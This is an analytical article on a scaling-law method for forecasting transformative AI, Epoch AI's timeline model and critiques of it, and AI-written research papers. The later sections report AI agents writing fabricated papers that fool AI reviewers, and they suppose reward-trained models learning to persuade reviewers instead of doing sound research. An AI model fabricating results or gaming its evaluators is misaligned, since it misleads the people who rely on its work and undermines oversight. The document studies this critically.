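Research involves proposing hypotheses, devising experiments and collecting data. In the post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett simplifies this to one task, writing high-quality papers. Tokens then replace chess moves, and the required k-performance depends on the length of a paper.

Epoch AI, which later turned the method into an interactive model, puts the average paper at 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens. Its staff were unsure how far k should exceed this. A poll among them gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, or nearly four average papers. Barnett and Besiroglu describe any guess at the right k as extremely speculative.

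### From length to computation

The next step is to find how much computation it takes to train a model with this k-performance. With the median settings, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Epoch's median slowdown factor is 53, so a human judge who needs 21,000 tokens corresponds to an ideal judge who needs about 400.
2. By the sequential test formula, the model's divergence from human text can then be at most 1.76/400, or 0.0044 nats per token.
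3. A scaling law gives the amount of training computation that brings a model's loss this close to the minimum.

The scaling law comes from researchers at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses. It takes its name from Chinchilla, a model they built to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, which Barnett and Besiroglu treat as the entropy of human text. The other two terms together make up the excess loss, which they treat as the KL divergence.

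Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), so a developer with a fixed budget has to balance the size of the model against the amount of data. With the best balance, Liu calculates that the excess loss for a budget of C operations is

1070 / C^0.154 nats per token

Setting this equal to 0.0044 gives about 10^35 FLOP. That is roughly five billion times Liu's figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25.

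Because the exponent is so small, the answer is very sensitive to k. Doubling k takes about 90 times as much computation, and multiplying k by ten takes about three million times as much. The relationship between k and computation is a straight line only on the logarithmic axes of Barnett and Besiroglu's graph, though they call it linear. The table shows results of the same calculation for other settings.

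| Tokens a human judge must need | Slowdown factor | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 (one paper) | 53 | about 100 | 10^31 |
| 21,000 (Epoch's median) | 53 | about 400 | 10^35 |
| 210,000 | 53 | about 4,000 | 10^41 |
| 21,000 | 10 | 2,100 | 10^40 |
| 21,000 | 3 | 7,000 | 10^43 |

All these figures assume that a formula fitted to much smaller models still holds with billions of times more computation. Sempere expected most of the uncertainty to come from this assumption and noted that a formula with so many adjustable numbers can fit past data and still be wrong about the future.

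The estimate of E shows how uncertain the fit is. In April 2024, Epoch researchers tried to reproduce DeepMind's result from the published graphs and found that the formula did not fit the data well. According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch's corrected version raised E from 1.69 to 1.82 nats per token. That 0.13-nat increase is about 30 times the divergence that the median settings allow.

A reader of Barnett's post raised a related problem, that E may be the limit of one kind of model rather than the entropy of human text. Barnett replied that the two should be equal if the range of possible models is large enough, but accepted that they might not be for real models, which can take only a limited amount of text into account. If they aren't equal, a model of that kind could approach the limit in the formula and still be easy to tell from a human, however much computation it used.

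### Why the result is an upper bound

The figure of 10^35 FLOP is meant as an upper bound because copying scientists may be an unnecessarily difficult way to automate science. A system might do good research in a way that no one would mistake for a person's. AI might also transform society without automating science. In either case, transformative AI could require less than 10^35 FLOP.

Barnett and Besiroglu call the bound "soft". Sempere, who recommended publishing the report, found the approach elegant but wanted its conditions stated more clearly. He summarised the result as a forecast of an upper bound on computation, which holds only if scaling laws continue and the simplifying assumptions introduce little error.

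One of those assumptions is that a model which meets the standard can do science as well as the people it copies. If it can't, the true requirement may be higher than the supposed upper bound. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this ability, because the median settings allow 0.0044 nats per token, or about 25 nats over a 5,600-token paper. After reading one paper, an ideal judge would typically put the odds that a model wrote it at about 60 billion to 1. In chess, the figure was only 0.28 nats per game, and that still allowed a shortfall of about 300 rating points. To reach 0.28 nats per paper with a slowdown factor of 53, the model would have to keep a human judge in doubt for about 330 papers.

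The slowdown factor therefore makes the forecast date for transformative AI earlier if judges are assumed to be less perceptive, because such judges are easier to satisfy and less computation is required. But passing a less perceptive judge is weaker evidence that the model can do science.

### From computation to a date

To turn the requirement into a date, Epoch AI projects three trends:

- Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Epoch starts from the rate in computer vision, about 0.4 orders of magnitude per year (a factor of 2.5), and adjusts it for other kinds of AI.
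- Developers spend more on training. Epoch estimates that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, and assumes that spending will grow by 146% to 246% a year until it approaches a limit set by the size of the world economy.
- Hardware improves, so each dollar buys more computation.

The model runs many simulations with different values for these trends and for the requirement. In each, transformative AI arrives in the first year when available computation, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeds the requirement.

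Epoch also adjusts the requirement in two ways. First, it reduces the probability of low values, since training runs of about 10^25 FLOP have not produced transformative AI. Second, because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch shrinks each value's distance from 10^25 to five sevenths of the original, measured in orders of magnitude, so that 10^35 becomes about 10^32. Epoch presents this as an automatic scaling and does not derive the fraction from data. After this second adjustment, the forecast is an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, not an upper bound.

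The largest training run of 2023 used about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on Epoch's figures, nearly seven orders of magnitude short of 10^32. Better algorithms and higher spending together add about 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, they would close the gap in roughly eight years, around 2031. By then a single training run would cost several hundred billion dollars. Better hardware would bring the date forward, and limits on spending could delay it.

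When Convergence Analysis examined the interactive model in May 2024, the model's median year for transformative AI was 2033, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 79% by 2100. Epoch's page now gives a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030, and its changelog has no explanation for the difference. Part of the difference may come from the assumed growth in spending. The main text's range for that growth is almost entirely above the 26% to 151% that Epoch reports for 2015 to 2022, while the technical specification on the same page still uses an average of about 63%.

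Epoch AI says that the output does not represent its authors' overall view of when transformative AI will arrive. Barnett was more sceptical, writing in his post that the approach would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, although he thought existing models were probably worse. He mainly compared it with Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the requirement from comparisons with the human brain and other biological processes. Its estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

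### How far the date moves

Convergence Analysis changed the two most uncertain settings in the interactive model and recorded the median year. The ranges for the slowdown factor run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Setting | Median year |
|---|---|
| Default (slowdown factor 6.6 to 433) | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor 5 to 100 | 2039 |
| Required length ten times greater | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor 2 to 5 | 2076 |

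The calculation uses only the required length divided by the slowdown factor, so requiring ten times the length has the same effect as assuming judges ten times as perceptive. None of the values looked wildly implausible to Convergence Analysis, yet varying them moved the median by more than 40 years.

Changes in the other direction made little difference, and the earliest median was 2025. The model assumes that transformative AI had not arrived by 2023, so there was little room for an earlier date.

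The 2057 result is especially relevant because a tenfold increase is easy to defend. In its own illustration, Convergence Analysis supposes that most papers are under 100 pages and that a judge needs 1,000 pages to identify the model. In Sempere's example, the judge also needs several papers. Both examples are more persuasive than a threshold close to the length of one paper, but they lead to a later date.

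The forecast also depends on the scaling law. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected law into an earlier version of the model, a computer notebook with different settings, the median year moved from 2054 to 2044 and the median compute requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. Because the notebook differs from the interactive model, these dates are not an update to the 2033 forecast.

### Two hundred years of world output

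Liu used the same method in January 2024 and reached a different conclusion. With a slowdown factor of 10, he estimated that GPT-4 could keep a judge in doubt for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A typical paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long, which would require about two billion times the computation under the scaling law. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the new model would cost $2 × 10^16, or about 200 years of world output. Even if the world economy grew by 2% a year and devoted half its output to the project, paying for the model would take 110 years.

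Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, by which he meant a model that only learns to predict lightly filtered text. It would need something else, such as better data or a better architecture.

Two billion times GPT-4's computation is about 4 × 10^34 FLOP, which is close to the 10^35 that follows from Epoch's median settings. Liu chose a shorter text and a more perceptive judge than Epoch did, but these two differences nearly cancel out. Liu and Epoch therefore disagree about how the cost will change. Liu kept algorithms and prices at GPT-4's level, whereas Epoch expects both to improve quickly and also reduces the computation required by a factor of about 1,000 before making its forecast.

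Liu's conclusion is also compatible with an upper bound. If imitation alone takes this much compute, developers have a strong reason to find a method that needs less, and the compute required for imitation is then a poor guide to when they will succeed. Barnett acknowledged that the bound might be so far above the real requirement that the approach would be "fairly useless".

### What a paper leaves out

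Most objections to using papers concern the difference between research and the text that reports it. Barnett answers that if judges find the papers to be of high quality, and not fraudulent or based on selective statistics, the process that produced them presumably included all the essential steps of research.

This answer requires a judge who can tell whether a paper's findings are real, and the text alone may not show that. Suppose scientists carry out many different experiments, each equally likely to succeed or fail, and report the results honestly. A model without a laboratory could write papers about the same experiments and choose each result by tossing a coin. Half of its reported results would be wrong, but even an ideal judge could not tell its papers from the scientists', however many it read, because both sets would have the same statistical distribution.

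An AI could write text that no judge can tell from a scientist's without being competent at science, so a judge would have to repeat some of the experiments. Chess doesn't have this problem, because the moves on the board determine who wins.

A reader of Barnett's post made a similar point, that most science requires looking at the world, which is why people spend so much on scientific equipment. Barnett agreed. He said he was mainly trying to predict when language models could reason reliably over long sequences, and that he had not defended the assumption that transformative AI would follow, which he also found questionable. This reply makes the method easier to defend, but it removes the link between the forecast and the automation of science.

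Another reader objected that important papers go beyond all previous ones, so a model that matches the existing literature may only be good at restating what people already know. Sempere similarly questioned whether texts containing new discoveries fit the report's statistical assumptions. Barnett replied that language models already produce new work, such as GPT-3.5's poetry, and seem to learn the skills behind the text as well as its patterns.

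The reply shows that a model can write something new, but not that it must write anything important to reach a high k-performance. Suppose a model writes exactly as scientists do, except that it never produces a paper as good as the best 10%. Each of its papers gives an ideal judge −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, of evidence, so the judge needs 21 papers to reach 90% confidence. If the model could match only the worse half of the literature, the judge would need four papers. The median settings require only that an ideal judge need about 400 tokens, which is less than a tenth of one paper. So if most of the value of science comes from a small share of papers, a model could pass easily and contribute very little.

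Research may also involve much more reasoning than appears in the paper. One reader gave the example of equations that describe nature, which are often short but require keeping many things in mind to find. The method can allow for this by setting k well above the length of a paper, but the computation required then rises steeply.

The scaling law describes internet text, of which scientific papers are a small part. One reader worried that a model's average loss might keep falling because the model was improving on other kinds of text, without any gain in scientific ability. In response to similar concerns, Barnett said he had no scaling data for scientific text and hoped someone would supply it.

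### AI-written papers and peer review

Liu suggested treating peer review as a Turing test for scientific papers. AI systems began to pass it in 2025. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments on a computer and writes up the results. Its developers submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored above the average acceptance threshold for human papers, though workshops have a lower standard than the main conference. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a language research conference, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

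A threshold of one paper, taken literally, would count these as successes. But peer reviewers decide whether a paper is worth publishing, not whether a machine wrote it, and their decisions vary a great deal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

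Automated reviewers have rated some systems even more favourably. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1% of its system's papers met an AI reviewer's standard for acceptance, and their average scores were higher than those of papers accepted at recent ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. The system started from accepted human papers, so it had help finding its research topics.

However, high scores from AI reviewers are poor evidence of sound research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI agents wrote fabricated papers without running any experiments. The AI reviewers tested accepted up to 82% of them. The accepted papers passed a judge without the competence they appeared to show, although human experts might have been harder to fool. *ScientistOne* (2026) found that unsound research limited the quality of AI-written papers more than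 poor writing did. One rejected paper claimed a delay of less than a millisecond, but its own table gave 7.9 milliseconds.

Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed judges. They gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

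The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They also used less than half their budget. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

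The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models. Their result doesn't directly contradict the claim that being indistinguishable from an expert implies competence, because the authors didn't think these papers looked like good research and found the writing unclear. It does show how much the verdict depends on the judge, since someone who has worked on the same question can find faults that a reviewer with only a few hours might miss.

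### Training that rewards results

The 2023 forecast assumes that models learn by imitating text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Barnett's emphasis has shifted in this direction. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he sees greater scale, especially in reinforcement learning and other training after the initial imitation, as a main source of progress. Ege Erdil, who commented on a draft of the 2023 report, thinks a new approach is necessary.

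Reinforcement learning makes an upper bound based on imitation less informative but doesn't invalidate it, because an upper bound allows for ways to reach the same ability with fewer resources. Reinforcement learning may produce scientific ability long before imitation would, just as learning from an engine worked better than copying people in chess.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's ability without improving its k-performance. Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't require it to write like a human, so its text may become easier to identify as machine-written when its work improves. The scaling law can't measure this progress because it predicts how closely a model matches human text. If transformative AI arrived by 2033 through reinforcement learning, the date would match the forecast but would not be evidence for the forecast's premise.

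Rewarding a model for its results works best when a program can check them. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which AI agents outperformed human experts at research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model more efficiently. An open-ended paper is harder to score. If the score came from an AI reviewer, the model might learn to write persuasively instead of doing better research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* notes that changes in wording alone can alter the scores AI reviewers give.

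### The proposed check on games

Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had tested their method. They suggested starting by using it to calculate how much computation is needed to reach human performance at tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then comparing the results with the computation that successful programs needed. No one appears to have published this comparison. Convergence Analysis tested how the forecast changes with different settings, but not whether the method gives correct answers.

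For chess, researchers would need a scaling law for models that predict human moves, a value of k, and the slowdown factor for grandmasters, which nobody has measured. Monroe and colleagues have trained imitation models of several sizes, which could supply some of the data for the scaling law.

Tic-tac-toe would be the easiest place to begin, but it shows a problem with the choice of k. Each player makes at most five moves, so by the reasoning in the chess example, a k-performance slightly above five should be enough. An expert never makes a losing mistake. Suppose a model plays like an expert except that it makes such a mistake on 18% of its moves. An ideal judge would still need about five moves on average to reach 90% confidence, yet the model would make a losing mistake in more than half of its full-length games.

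The comparison with past programs would also be a weak test, because an upper bound passes whenever the actual computation is lower. Many successful game programs rely on search or self-play, so they may need far less computation than an imitation model would. The method could then pass even if its estimate for imitation were much too high, or if models that reached the required k still played badly. A stronger test would train imitation models of increasing size and measure each one's k-performance and playing strength, to see whether they reach expert strength by the time they reach the chosen k.
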